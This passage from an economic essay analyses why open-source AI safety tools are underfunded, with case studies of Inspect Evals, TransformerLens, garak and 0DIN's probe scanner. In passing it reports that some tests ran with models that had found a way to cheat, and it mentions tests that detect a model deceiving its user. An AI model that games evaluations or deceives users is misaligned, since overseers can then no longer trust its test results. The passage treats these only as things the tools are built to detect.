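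Nelson (2006) still accepted most of this almost half a century later, in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, but he corrected his earlier assumption that nobody could patent basic scientific findings. Companies had since done so. He objected to these patents because progress usually comes from many people trying competing ideas, and the holder of a patent on a research input can decide who gets to try. An AI company that keeps an interpretability tool for its own staff has similar power without a patent.

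Nelson had also come to dislike explaining every public institution as a response to market failure. He called this explanation of public funding for university research "simplistic and biased" because universities have their own traditions and ways of advancing science. His criticism also applies to safety tools. The UK institute commissioned Inspect because it had models to test, not to correct a failure in the market for evaluation software. Even if investors will underfund safety tools, a ministry or a foundation might not choose the right ones or run them well.

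Economists have raised other objections to public support for research. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a National Academies report on American support for computing, acknowledges serious theoretical objections. But it reads the empirical record as supporting the presumption that too little money goes into scientific and technological knowledge without government help.

### Crowding out

If users and investors underfund a tool, a donor or government can try to make up the shortfall, but the new money may displace what others were already giving. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, analysed contributors who each decide how much to give based on what the others give. They found that a small transfer of wealth from one contributor to another leaves total contributions unchanged. A larger transfer can change the total by changing who contributes.

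The result that matters most to funders is that if a government takes a fixed sum from people who already give and spends it on the same good, they reduce their gifts by that sum and the total doesn't change. Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in *Twenty surprising years of BBV*, recall how startling this was when it appeared. They also list the finding that making incomes more equal can reduce the supply of a public good, which fits Olson's large user.

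In the invented example, suppose the government taxes the large institute 75 thousand dollars and uses the money to employ a maintainer half-time. The institute wanted one full-time maintainer in total, so it now pays only for the other half. An outside grant also replaces the institute's spending. The first 150 thousand dollars lets the institute stop paying, so a grant of 300 thousand produces two maintainers, not three. With ten equal organisations, nobody was paying to begin with, so the whole grant adds to the supply. Donors should therefore look for tools that no large user supports and be wary of those that a company would have paid for anyway.

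Complete crowding out requires contributors to care only about the total supply, whoever pays for it. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, argued that this account of charity fails to match even the broadest facts about giving, because it implies that the fraction of people who give will shrink towards zero as the economy grows. People must have other motives, and a company that funds a tool for publicity or influence has some reason to continue after a grant arrives. Barbieri and Malueg studied contributors with private information and found that a dollar of outside money could displace exactly a dollar of theirs, less than a dollar or more. So a foundation cannot work out from theory alone how much its grant to a tool like Inspect will add to the tool's total funding. It would have to find out what the existing funders plan to do.

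### People who never use the tools

Everything so far would also apply to a free library for drawing charts. Safety tools differ because much of their benefit may go to people who neither use them nor buy anything from those who do. If a test shows that a model will help attackers break into hospital computers, and the developer corrects this before release, the patients benefit, even though they are not the developer's customers and have probably never heard of the test.

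This changes who ought to pay. If the public also gains 600 ln(1+G) thousand dollars in the example of the ten equal organisations, the total marginal benefit becomes 1,200/(1+G), and the right number of maintainers rises from three to seven. The ten users would still stop at three even if they cooperated perfectly, because that is the best number for them. An industry association could therefore end free riding among its members and still fund fewer than half the maintainers the tool should have.

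The figure for the public benefit is invented, and for real tools it is very hard to estimate. A test protects people only if someone acts on the result. An interpretability library might contribute to a method that prevents a disaster, or to a few hundred papers that change nothing outside the field. Someone who expects advanced AI to be dangerous and testing to help will put the public benefit far above what users would pay, and someone who doubts either will not. Recognising that the tools are a public good doesn't settle that disagreement, but it does explain why users' own budgets are a poor guide to the public benefit.

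Developers also have a reason not to fund open safety tools that makers of charting software rarely have, because a good safety tool may expose faults in their products. A developer gains by finding a fault privately before release, but it may lose sales if an outsider finds and publishes it. It could therefore spend heavily on internal testing and still not want to improve the open version that its critics use.

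*AI as commons* (Kostakis and Tympas, 2025), an essay in favour of community control of AI, goes further and describes a corporate incentive "to obscure rather than disclose". This is too strong as a general description. Anthropic released Petri and Bloom, which outsiders can use on Anthropic's own models, and companies have reasons to want testing to be cheap and credible. More plausibly, the developers whose models would do worst in a public audit have the least reason to help pay for it.

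Developers' reluctance to pay for a tool is also a misleading sign of its value. If an audit leads a customer to switch from one developer to a safer rival, the first developer loses a sale and the rival gains one, so society loses little and the customer gets a better product. Asking developers what they would pay for better public audits would count the first developer's loss but miss most of the gain to everyone else.

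### AI safety as a global public good

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to AI safety as a whole. Its 16 authors include researchers at British, American and Chinese institutions. A global public good is one whose benefits cross borders, such as a stable climate. The paper argues that markets may supply too little AI safety because a company bears the cost of its precautions but cannot capture all the benefits. Companies and states may also wait for others to act.

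Blomquist and colleagues treat safe and reliable AI systems as the public good, comparable to clean air, and open-source evaluation tools as one means of providing it. These tools can spread widely without losing value but, unlike the atmosphere, people have to build and actively maintain them. Blomquist and colleagues also point out that safety work needs computing power, money and specialist staff. These are all scarce and their owners can withhold them, so a tool can be free to everyone while only a few people control the resources needed to run it.

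Public goods also differ in how individual efforts combine, and the paper describes three patterns. Sometimes the total effort counts, as when many countries reduce a pollutant. Sometimes the weakest member determines the result, as when a disease spreads from the country with the poorest surveillance. Sometimes one breakthrough is enough for everyone. A safety tool can follow more than one of these patterns over its life. Designing a framework is close to a breakthrough, because one good design will serve the whole field and a single generous funder can pay for it. Maintenance depends on total effort, year after year. This may partly explain why it is easier to get a tool written than to keep it going.

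Blomquist and colleagues discuss Olson's large user as a "privileged group", his term for actors who gain enough from a public good to supply it whatever others do. They suggest that powerful states could play this role for AI safety, for instance by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests. They warn that states acting separately may also intensify the race between them and so undo some of the benefit.

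The paper has several reservations about the label. One is that if safety is everyone's responsibility, the leading developers may feel less responsible for it, although they have the most power to make their systems safe. Another is that companies may invest less in safety research if they must pay for it and share the results. This is a problem for anyone who wants to fund tools by persuading companies to give them away, because companies that expect pressure to release their tools might build fewer of them.

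Safety and capability are also hard to separate. Better interpretability could help people oversee a model and also help them build a more powerful one, so a state may hesitate to share it with a rival. The paper treats monitoring tools and test protocols as fairly separable from capabilities, but not evaluation frameworks that need sophisticated AI reasoning. By that division, a program that runs a fixed set of questions would be easier to share than an auditing tool that depends on a very capable model. The overlap also weakens the claim that capital will underfund all safety tools, since a company may pay for a library that helps it improve its models.

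### Enclosure

The argument so far has been that capital underfunds shared tools. Some critics complain instead that companies use what volunteers have built and then take control of it. They call this enclosure, after the fencing of common land by private owners.

Kostakis and Tympas give the example of GNU/Linux, the free operating system whose supporters hoped in the 1990s that it would democratise technology. It became widely used, and the largest technology companies built their businesses on it and other open-source software, while many contributors made no direct profit. Kostakis and Tympas ask whether AI will repeat the pattern. Their proposed remedies include direct public funding for projects that maintain tools people use, and procurement rules that favour software under genuine community control over "open-source" models that companies increasingly co-opt.

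Linux is a better example of unpaid use than of enclosure. Anyone can still copy and change it, and Benkler would say that a company running it on a million servers has taken nothing from its developers. A company cannot enclose the released code of a safety tool either. If the tool is under the MIT licence, the company can make a closed version, but the open one remains. It can also hire the maintainers, acquire the project's name or decide which features to build next. If a tool has only one or two maintainers, the company could then control everything except the existing code.

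The two complaints lead to different predictions. If neglect is the problem, tools will have too few maintainers, whereas under enclosure a tool may have plenty, all working on what their employer wants. More company money would help with neglect but could make enclosure worse. Both complaints can be true of the same tool at different times, since a project that has gone unfunded for years is in a weak position when a company offers to take it over.

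A stricter licence is one possible defence. Kostakis and Tympas describe Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand that collected 310 hours of speech from 2,500 people in ten days and trained its own AI model on the recordings to help revive the Māori language. It wrote a licence intended to stop anyone from using the recordings against the community. A safety tool could adopt restrictions too, but it would face a problem that Te Hiku did not, because much of the value of a tool like Petri comes from AI companies running it on their own models. A licence that kept those companies away would reduce the safety benefit along with the risk of capture.

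The essay's account of motive is stronger than its evidence. It cites earlier work for the claim that even widely used open-source AI projects struggle to get lasting support, but it gives no case of a company enclosing a safety tool. It also assumes that communities would govern such tools better than companies do, though it is not obvious who the community would be for software that a few hundred specialists understand. The patients in the hospital also have an interest in good tests, but most of them could not review the code.

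### Free software that already exists

A sceptic could object that if the theory of public goods were right, companies would not give away AI software, yet they give away a lot of it. They release the standard libraries for building neural networks for free. Hugging Face maintains Transformers, NVIDIA maintains garak and Microsoft maintains PyRIT.

The theory allows for useful software to exist even when it is underfunded. In the version of the example with one large user, a self-interested institute pays for a maintainer, and nine other organisations use her work for free. The tool works and all ten users are satisfied, so there is no visible sign of a shortage, but the supply is one maintainer when it ought to be 4.6. Existing software shows that somebody gained enough to pay for some of it, but the shortfall could still be almost any size.

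Companies tend to release software that brings in customers, helps them recruit or makes their other products more valuable. A library that helps people build models on a company's hardware does all three, but a test that reveals when a model is deceiving its user may do none of them. A large supply of free AI software is therefore weak evidence about the supply of safety tools, and nobody can list the safety tools that were never written.

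Still, the sceptic is right that the theory alone doesn't prove there is a serious shortage. It shows that self-interest leads to underfunding, but people also write tools for other reasons, which may offset this. A safety tool may also be so cheap that one or two users meet nearly all the need. If each of the nine smaller organisations gained 6 ln(1+G) instead of 60 ln(1+G), the right number of maintainers would be about 1.4, and the institute's one maintainer would be close enough.

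So those who see a shortfall need to show that adding a maintainer to a particular tool would be worth more than her salary to everyone affected, and those who think supply is adequate need to show the opposite. The number of free packages on GitHub is not evidence for either side.

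## The case that companies will pay for them

About 25 years ago, economists and programmers developed a theory to predict which free software a company will release and maintain. At the time, computer companies were paying people to write software that the companies could not sell. IBM reportedly spent over $1 billion on open-source projects in 2001 alone (Lerner and Tirole, 2004, *The Economics of Technology Sharing*). If the theory also holds for AI safety tools, some of them don't need charitable funding.

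### Cheap complements

Products that people tend to use together, such as cars and petrol, are called complements. If petrol gets cheaper, people buy more cars. In *Strategy Letter V*, the software developer Spolsky (2002) concluded that companies should try to make the complements of their own products as cheap as possible, and that most of the big spenders on open source were doing this. IBM was becoming a consulting business, and cheap software creates work for consultants. Sun and Hewlett-Packard sold computers, which need desktop software. Both had tried to write their own and were not good at it, so they paid a small company, Ximian, to improve a free desktop.

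Testing software could increase demand for chips and cloud services. A bank that can't tell whether a chatbot is safe for customers to use may not buy the computing power to run one. NVIDIA and the cloud companies make money whichever model the bank chooses, so a bad result for one model does them little harm. A developer that sells its own model takes more of a risk by funding free tests, because the results may reassure its customers or send them to a rival.

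Lerner and Tirole (2002), in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, give the example of Intel, which makes processors for personal computers. If the free operating system Linux replaced Windows, computers would cost less, so Intel could sell more processors at the same price and earn more profit. It would change the price only if that raised profit further.

But every other seller of processors would gain too. Lerner and Tirole therefore expect companies to give limited support to open-source projects unless they form a consortium. An invented example shows why. Suppose that a maintainer costs 150 thousand dollars a year, and that better free testing software brings more business to every company that hosts AI models. In thousands of dollars a year, each maintainer adds the following profit:

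| Maintainer | All hosts together | A host with half the market | A host with 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400 | 200 | 120 |
| Second | 200 | 100 | 60 |
| Third | 100 | 50 | 30 |

The industry as a whole should hire two maintainers. The host with half the market hires one, and a host with 30 per cent hires none. Three hosts with 30 per cent each would hire two if they acted together, because the second maintainer would bring them a combined 180 thousand. Market share matters here in the same way as the large user's needs did in Olson's account. But even together, the hosts would count only their own profits and ignore what the tool is worth to a doctoral student or a hospital patient.

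AI developers have formed something like a consortium. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes a fund that pools over $10 million from leading developers and philanthropists. The fund supports research and independent evaluations, so a tool's maintainer would benefit only if a grant happened to include her work.

A company that already owns a program must also consider what it could earn by selling it. Lerner and Tirole's rule is that releasing the code pays when the extra profit on the complement exceeds the profit lost on the program. Suppose the host with half the market could make 100 thousand a year by selling its scanner. Giving the scanner away would gain it only 50 thousand after paying one maintainer, so it should keep selling. But if a rival dominated the scanner market and the host could earn only 10 thousand from its own,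 it should release the code. Companies are therefore most likely to give away programs that are losing to a competitor's.

This theory can explain too much, because almost anything is a complement of something. Spolsky partly admits this. He explains the release of Netscape's browser as a clever strategy, then says the managers probably didn't know what they were doing. He also complains that Sun promoted Java, which let programs run on any machine and so made Sun's own hardware easier to replace. His theory describes what a sensible company would do, which isn't always what companies do.

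### Staff, standards and credibility

An open tool can benefit a company even if it doesn't help sell a complement. Students learn free software at university, so the company spends less on training those it hires. Outsiders' contributions also help it decide whom to hire. Lerner and Tirole describe a study of 147 contributors to Apache, the web server software, in which people who reached the project's higher ranks earned 14 to 29 per cent more. How much they contributed made little difference to their pay. But competitors can also see who the company's best programmers are and try to poach them.

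A popular tool may become a standard, which lets its owner influence what the field measures and encourages other companies to write compatible software. Many companies have built successful products on NVIDIA's scanner *garak*, according to its home page.

Customers and regulators can also rerun an open test, so a developer with good results doesn't have to ask them to trust a private score. And releasing the code reassures users that the company cannot take the tool away later.

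### Tools released from in-house

NVIDIA's support for garak fits the theory of complements well. The scanner's creator, Leon Derczynski, first kept the repository in his personal account, and it later moved to NVIDIA's. NVIDIA then included garak in *Safety for Agentic AI*, a free guide for businesses that want to use open models. A business that follows the guide scans a model with garak and retrains it to fix the weaknesses. It then deploys the model through NVIDIA's deployment software, NIM, and adds another NVIDIA product, NeMo Guardrails, to block unsafe behaviour. The business therefore ends up using NVIDIA's other software along with the free scanner, and quite possibly its chips.

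NVIDIA pays for garak's maintenance and promises to continue. The developers answer bug reports, and version 0.15.0, released by May 2026 according to Cankurt's *Garak*, added tests for AI agents that use software tools. But NVIDIA stopped maintaining the guide on 22 April 2026 and told readers to use its NeMo services instead, according to *NVIDIA AI Blueprint*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' directory of open-source projects.

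Despite company funding, a single contributor apparently made about three-quarters of the changes to garak. Ecosyste.ms counted 1,287 changes by 28 people up to May 2025 and scored the distribution of work at 0.26, where zero would mean that one person had made every change. Many volunteer projects also rely heavily on one person, although NVIDIA could presumably hire a replacement if garak's main contributor left.

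Microsoft has a simpler reason to maintain PyRIT, which is that its own red team needs such a program whether or not anyone else uses it. Publishing the code costs little extra, and outsiders may send back fixes or new attacks. Microsoft should therefore maintain PyRIT for as long as the red team relies on it, but it has less reason to add features that only outsiders want.

A company that releases its code may get little free labour in return. After Netscape opened part of its browser code in 1998, outside developers made only about two dozen postings in the first year. The program's parts were too entangled for a newcomer to work on just one. Programmers were also suspicious because Netscape had proposed a licence that would have let it turn the shared code back into a private product.

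### Open core

Some companies give away a basic open-source program and charge for extra features or to run it for customers, a business model called open core. Promptfoo did this before OpenAI bought it. Mozilla does it with a scanner from its AI security team, 0DIN.

The 0DIN scanner uses garak and adds a graphical interface, scheduled scans and comparisons between models. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* lists 179 free probes, each trying a technique for attacking a model. Six more come from Mozilla's bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for discovering new attacks. The enterprise edition includes nearly 500 probes for techniques Mozilla has not yet made public, and Mozilla manages the scanner for the customer.

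The free edition has no locked features, according to 0DIN's *Open-Source AI Security Scanner*. Paying customers get earlier warning of attacks and have the software run for them. This division makes commercial sense, because knowing about a new attack is most valuable before developers have learned to block it. The free edition also advertises the paid one, and Mozilla says that keeping its tools private would have made 0DIN only marginally stronger.

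Open core probably pays for maintaining the scanner, since paying customers need it to work. It supports the free probes less well. Mozilla intends to release more probes as it discloses vulnerabilities, but it would have less to sell if it released them all at once. 0DIN's sales also don't automatically pay for garak, which the scanner depends on.

Competition from open-source projects could lead an open-core company to share less of its code. Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes analyse companies that can open some parts of a program and keep others closed. Users improve the open parts, but those parts also become a free competitor to the company's product. They find that a company may become "more closed" when it faces an outside open-source project. So if volunteers built an excellent scanner, a company might respond by opening less of its own.

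Venture-funded companies make a similar choice about what to release openly. Goodfire, an interpretability company, published sparse autoencoders for two of Meta's Llama models in January 2025 and offered a hosted service with tools for altering a model's behaviour. A published autoencoder needs little maintenance, but it becomes less useful as researchers move to newer models, and someone must pay to train new autoencoders for those. Snorkel AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers, helps outsiders publish benchmarks but keeps its platform closed.

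Investors sometimes fund open projects directly. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has given grants to the benchmark producers SWE-Bench and ARC Prize and to teams building open-source AI infrastructure, according to the firm's *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation*. An investor with stakes in many AI companies may gain from infrastructure they all use, much as a cloud company does.

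### Grants and credits

Snorkel launched its Open Benchmarks Grants in February 2026 with a $3 million commitment. In announcing the first projects, Snorkel AI (2026) promised "funding" and help from its staff. But according to its *Terms & conditions*, "No cash funding is provided", and any stated amount is the estimated value of services. Researchers receive help with data and engineering, and partner companies may add computing credits. The researchers own what they make but must release it under an open licence.

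Snorkel gets its name on prominent benchmarks and closer ties to the people who build them. It may also gain customers, because a hard benchmark shows developers what their models can't do, and Snorkel sells the kind of data they might use to improve those models.

Most of the first projects are new tests of ability, such as Agents' Last Exam, which has more than 1,500 professional tasks and a target of 5,000. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, however, the team repaired an existing benchmark by correcting 28 tasks and setting up continuous checking. Snorkel's grants can therefore support maintenance, but donated engineering hours don't give a maintainer an income, and Snorkel may end a project's participation at any time.

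The AI company Thinking Machines Lab runs Tinker, a service for training open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, it offers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for safety research on these models. It had recently released two open-weight models of its own, so the grants give it research on their safety, as well as researchers who know how to use Tinker.

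Credits are worth as much as cash only to someone who would have spent the cash on the same service. Suppose a university group had budgeted $10,000 for Tinker. A $50,000 credit frees that $10,000 for other uses, such as a maintainer's salary, but the remaining $40,000 can only buy extra training runs. If the company had given $50,000 in cash instead, the group could have paid the maintainer in the earlier example, who cost $150,000 a year, for four months. Credits also cost the company less than their face value if it normally charges more than it spends on the computing.

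These credits expire after 12 months under Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026), and the company does not cover university overheads. In June 2026, the company was also offering cash for research on a different subject. Its *Interactivity Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) promised $100,000 by bank transfer, which recipients could have used to pay a programmer, and let universities take up to 10 per cent for overheads.

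Credits do pay for the computing that maintenance requires. With credits from a model provider, contributors to Inspect Evals could check more than a small sample of each test. But they need to run models from several developers, and Tinker credits would help only with the open-weight models that Tinker supports.

### Whose work gets paid for

Critics worry that grants of this kind bring researchers onto the sponsor's platform. In *On AI Funding and Open Source Sustainability*, Yoon argues that AI companies' programmes for open source, including Anthropic's Glasswing, tie research to a platform through usage credits, and that the results can improve the sponsor's models. He doesn't think this is wrong in itself, but he asks whether maintainers get a fair share of the value. A group that had written its experiments for Tinker would also have to rewrite some of them to switch platforms when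 its credits ran out.

Sponsors can reply that the results are open to everyone. Thinking Machines Lab claims no ownership of the research and requires any published work to carry an open licence. This is a reasonable answer for a dataset or a finding, which people can use without Tinker. It doesn't help much with software written to run on Tinker. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* offers research grants for that kind of open-source software.

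The choice of topics is harder to defend. Thinking Machines Lab suggests studying how to make safeguards survive later training and how to estimate the harm an open-weight model could do. Both are important safety problems, but they also matter commercially to a company with open-weight models. Its cash grants followed the same pattern. It announced them shortly after presenting its own "interaction models", according to Granted AI's *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants*. The company says its list of safety topics is not exhaustive and invites other proposals.

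Snorkel uses an outside committee to address the worry about influence. Six researchers and engineers help review proposals, and Snorkel AI's *Funding the next wave of frontier benchmarks* says that the company "does not direct their decisions". One of the six co-founded Snorkel, and another works for Hugging Face, which supports the programme. The committee may still judge each proposal fairly. But Snorkel had already decided to pay for benchmarks, so even a committee with no ties to the company couldn't have spent the money on maintaining TransformerLens.

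Thinking Machines Lab keeps more control over its recipients, who need written approval before publishing work that uses its materials or mentions the company. This condition applies to its cash grants as well as its credits. A company would find it awkward to block an embarrassing result, but researchers may avoid the subject if they think the company might do so.

A new benchmark gives a sponsor something to announce, which a year of routine fixes does not. In *The Open Source Sustainability Crisis*, Willison complains that maintainers can earn a living only by doing something else as well, such as founding a company, running a hosted service or writing books. Open core has this problem too, because the features customers pay for compete with the free base for programmers' time.

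The best evidence that companies will sometimes pay for upkeep is garak, which NVIDIA was still improving three years after the repository appeared. Snorkel also supported repairs to Terminal-Bench. But each sponsor still had a use for the tool or the attention it brought. NVIDIA's abandoned guide suggests that support can end quickly when a company has a newer product to promote.

### Which tools should be well kept

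If the complements argument is right, how well a tool is maintained should depend on who gains from it. Security scanners should be well maintained because they help companies sell AI products to nervous customers. So should the capability benchmarks that developers use to advertise their models. Interpretability libraries used mainly by academics should be less well maintained, as should tests likely to embarrass their funders.

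People who expect capital to underfund the tools can agree with this argument about the academic libraries and the embarrassing tests. They disagree about the scanners and the capability benchmarks, because they expect a company that shares the benefit with its competitors to stop paying too early, as the host with half the market did. If companies pay enough for complements, another maintainer would add little to a tool like garak. If free riding is serious even among companies that profit from the tool, garak should have important work that nobody has time to do.

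Anyone testing these predictions should decide which tools are complements before looking at how well they are maintained. Otherwise a believer in the theory can call every well-maintained tool a complement and every neglected one an exception. Petri would be hard to classify. It was useful to Anthropic, which used it on its own models, but outsiders could also use it to find faults in those models. Anthropic has since handed it to Meridian Labs.

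## How large the shortfall is

The maintainers of two widely used tools have published enough about their budgets to provide real examples of a shortage. Inspect Evals, the collection of ready-made tests, had a government as its main customer. TransformerLens, the interpretability library, is free for researchers. Both projects had to ask donors for maintenance money in 2025, and each asked for far less than the $150,000 salary in the invented examples.

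### Inspect Evals in autumn 2025

Arcadia Impact had run Inspect Evals under contract to AISI since January 2025. By September the collection held more than 90 evaluations, and its users included AISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), METR and the research institute RAND. Arcadia estimated the work it had delivered so far at about £110,000, and it had often also paid contractors from its own budget.

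To keep up with the growing workload, Arcadia asked for enough money to expand its team from 1.5 to 3.0 full-time equivalent staff, but it got enough for only 1.2. Arcadia blamed budget constraints and a new requirement to include 20 per cent value added tax in the contract, which returned part of the government's money to the government. The contract for September to November came to £53,000.

Based on past records, Arcadia needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to meet its promised response times (three days for a first reply, for example) more than 80 per cent of the time, but it expected to have fewer than 45. The appeal gives no period for these figures, but they are almost certainly weekly, because 1.2 people working 37.5 hours a week make exactly 45 hours. The team was therefore short by at least 23 hours a week, or about 0.6 of a full-time position. That estimate left out urgent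 requests, further growth and any work to improve the tests.

Arcadia calculated that another $50,000 would bring the quarter's budget to £90,000 and pay for about 3.0 FTE. At £30,000 per person per quarter, the missing 23 hours a week would have cost roughly £18,000 for the quarter, or £74,000 a year. The contract was running at £212,000 a year, about 0.3 per cent of the £66 million that UK AISI says it receives annually.

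In September, Arcadia asked users how the shortage had affected them and got detailed replies from six people at AISI and two at CAISI. Some users did not trust the tests and ran their own quality checks, so several teams were doing the same work. Some tests crashed. Others ran with unnoticed faults, such as badly configured tools or models that had found a way to cheat. Changing how a test scored answers often meant editing the source code.

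These complaints are better evidence than a count of unanswered messages, because they describe problems that users had. But some of the testimonials in the same appeal are more positive. One contributor wrote that reviews usually arrived within 24 hours. Another had five of his six changes (83 per cent) reviewed within three business days, just above the target. Arcadia had asked supporters for these statements, and the contributors were presumably describing the team before its budget fell. The testimonials suggest that 1.5 FTE had been about enough to keep contributors happy, though not to fix the problems that government testers complained about.

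Donors closed the gap, including several regrantors, people to whom Manifund gives a budget to donate as they see fit. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, gave $10,000, and Neel Nanda gave the last $20,000. Hobbhahn thought the project deserved a large funder and "hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars". Nanda, who noted that evaluations were not his field, agreed that a larger funder should take over in the longer term.

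The project got its money, but only for three months. Arcadia had described the $50,000 as a bridge while it looked for lasting support, and part of the staff time the money paid for would go to that search. The donations probably displaced little government money that quarter, since AISI had already set its contribution. The effect on later contracts is harder to guess, but an institute has less reason to pay in full after donors have made up the difference once.

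The arrangement did not last. Jay Bailey, whom Arcadia had hired as technical lead that autumn, later wrote in a forum comment that the team was restructuring and that he was unsure about further hiring. The collection stopped accepting new tests in May 2026, and Generality Labs now maintains it.

Inspect Evals gives two reasons for the change other than money. First, some tests need conflicting versions of the same software. Second, users want thoroughly checked tests, but thorough checks put contributors off. Helm, a tool for installing software on groups of servers, gave up its central collection after similar trouble. A bigger team at Inspect Evals might only have postponed the decision.

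The 68-hour estimate therefore describes a process that is no longer used. A language model now reviews proposed changes first, and contributors can expect a human review in "a couple of days", according to Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*. The central team probably needs fewer hours per test than before. However, most failed quality checks no longer keep a test off the register, and users see the results and decide for themselves. The people who run the tests are again responsible for some of the checking that Arcadia wanted to do once for everybody.

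### TransformerLens on $5,000 a month

The sums at TransformerLens were smaller still. In 2025 Bryce Meyer, then its maintainer, asked for $13,000 on Manifund to spend two months on the redesign that became version 3.0. He would take $10,000 and pay $3,000 to Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. Meyer wrote that $30,000 would let him manage the library for the rest of the year.

Nanda, who had suggested that Meyer apply, paid for the two months. He disclosed that he had created the library and that some of his own projects would benefit. Meyer later reported that full-time development had funding until the end of 2025, but did not name the source. This appeal also succeeded, and the funding was again due to end in a few months.

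Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, a supporter of the appeal, pointed out that more than 500 public code repositories relied on the library, including some from Meta, METR, Apollo Research and the safety organisation Redwood Research. Meyer's $5,000 a month comes to $60,000 a year, or $120 for each of 500 repositories. Many of these are probably abandoned experiments or coursework, and the count misses everyone who keeps their code private. Even so, a research group with an active project would surely pay a few hundred dollars a year to avoid losing the library. Nobody is in a position to collect that money, which makes this a small example of Samuelson's problem.

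Meyer's rate was also low. Arcadia's budget works out at about $160,000 a year for each full-time person, and the Inspect developer who raised money month by month asked Manifund donors for $10,000 each time, twice what Meyer asked for. The amount requested in an appeal is what one maintainer will accept, which may be well below the cost of replacing him. A funder who budgeted $60,000 a year for TransformerLens and then had to hire an engineer at Arcadia's rate would be about $100,000 a year short.

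Meyer stepped back, and Larson became primary maintainer in February 2026, two months before version 3.0 came out. Larson does not say why Meyer left, so linking his departure to the end of the 2025 funding would be a guess. Larson says that the two had worked together in a previous job, that Meyer told him about the library, and that he began contributing in autumn 2025. His ten years' experience was in business software rather than interpretability research.

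The succession turned out well, but it depended on one man having a capable former colleague with time to spare, and hundreds of projects relied on the library. Funding a second maintainer would have given some protection against a worse outcome, but such protection is easy to leave out of a budget because it isn't needed in most years.

### Money for the neighbours

Donors appear to have some money for testing AI, since several organisations that do related work have raised, or set out to raise, sums in the millions.

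| Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | $22.7 million (October 2026) | General support |
| Epoch AI | $8.5 million (April 2025) | General support |
| Transluce | $11 million sought for one year | Research, tools, evaluations and policy work |
| AVERI | $7.5 million raised, $13 million sought | An institute with 14 staff |
| Inspect Evals | $50,000 (autumn 2025) | Three months of extra maintenance |
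| TransformerLens | $13,000 asked for, with a goal of $30,000 (2025) | Two months of development, or the rest of the year |

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and builds benchmarks. Both of its grants in the table came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. The October 2026 grant alone would pay for more than 45 years of Inspect Evals at the size Arcadia wanted. Transluce is a nonprofit that builds software for overseeing AI systems, and its $11 million is a fundraising target. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, campaigns for outside audits of AI companies. Its figures come from The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, which gives no period for the $13 million.

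These are whole organisations with researchers to pay, so a software library should cost less. But the comparison rules out the explanation that donors interested in testing AI could not have afforded another $50,000.

It is harder to establish whether donors neglect maintenance, because general support can pay for it without itemizing it. Epoch AI may spend much of its $22.7 million on maintaining benchmarks. Where donors do name a purpose, they favor new work over maintenance. Epoch AI's list includes $70,000 from Coefficient Giving in March 2025 to improve FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark. Two months earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner had given $200,000 to try out a new benchmark. The pooled AI Safety Fund chose a group of projects from more than 100 proposals. Those named in Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* include new research on AI agents' hacking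 skills and on their ability to carry out large-scale harm.

Abbas and colleagues acknowledge funding for Inspect Evals from Open Philanthropy for the volunteer cohorts and from AISI for maintenance. This split was sensible as long as AISI's funding kept pace with the volunteers' work. But every new test they wrote added to the maintenance AISI had to fund, and in autumn 2025 AISI paid for less maintenance.

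Transluce built Docent, a program for analysing what AI agents did during a test. More than 25 organisations have used it, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR and Apollo Research, and it was part of the safety analysis of Claude 4 before release. Transluce earns about 20 per cent of its funding from customers. It planned to put 60 per cent of new donations into expanding its research, including more engineers, ten times as much computing and an infrastructure team, with 15 per cent for evaluating new models and 10 per cent for governance. The plan does not list maintenance separately, and Transluce does not publish what it spends on Docent.

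Still, Docent's engineers do not have to appeal for money every three months. TransformerLens had a maintainer who wrote his own appeals, but Docent's engineers work for an organisation that has some paying customers, a research programme that donors find exciting and a chief executive who raises money. The organisation can pay for Docent's maintenance from the same budget as its research.

This suggests that donors fund organisations more readily than upkeep, and that a tool does well when an organisation has adopted it. One reason is that a $50,000 request takes a foundation about as much work to assess as a $500,000 one, so small requests are an inefficient use of staff time. Regrantors can decide quickly, but they have small budgets and interests of their own. Donors may also think that somebody else is already responsible for a tool with government backing.

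Large donors may also have decided that more maintenance of these tools wasn't worth the money. This is hard to rule out because foundations seldom publish their reasons for saying no. Hobbhahn clearly thought more maintenance was worth funding. His organisation uses Inspect, so he knew the subject but also stood to gain from that funding.

### What free software is worth

People who want more money for open-source software often cite a figure of $8.8 trillion. *The Value of Open Source Software*, a January 2024 Harvard Business School working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, estimated that the most widely used open-source packages were worth that much to the companies using them. It also estimated that writing the same packages again would cost $4.15 billion, which makes the first figure about 2,100 times the second.

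Both start from the same calculation. Hoffmann and his co-authors counted the lines of code in each package and used a standard model called COCOMO II to convert them into programmers' time, which they priced at programmers' wages. Call the result for package *i* its rewriting cost, cᵢ, and let nᵢ be the number of companies that use it. Then

cost of replacing everything once = c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …

value to users = n₁c₁ + n₂c₂ + n₃c₃ + …

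The 2,100 is therefore the average number of companies using each package, weighted toward expensive packages. The two totals differ because code is a public good, so many companies can use the same package.

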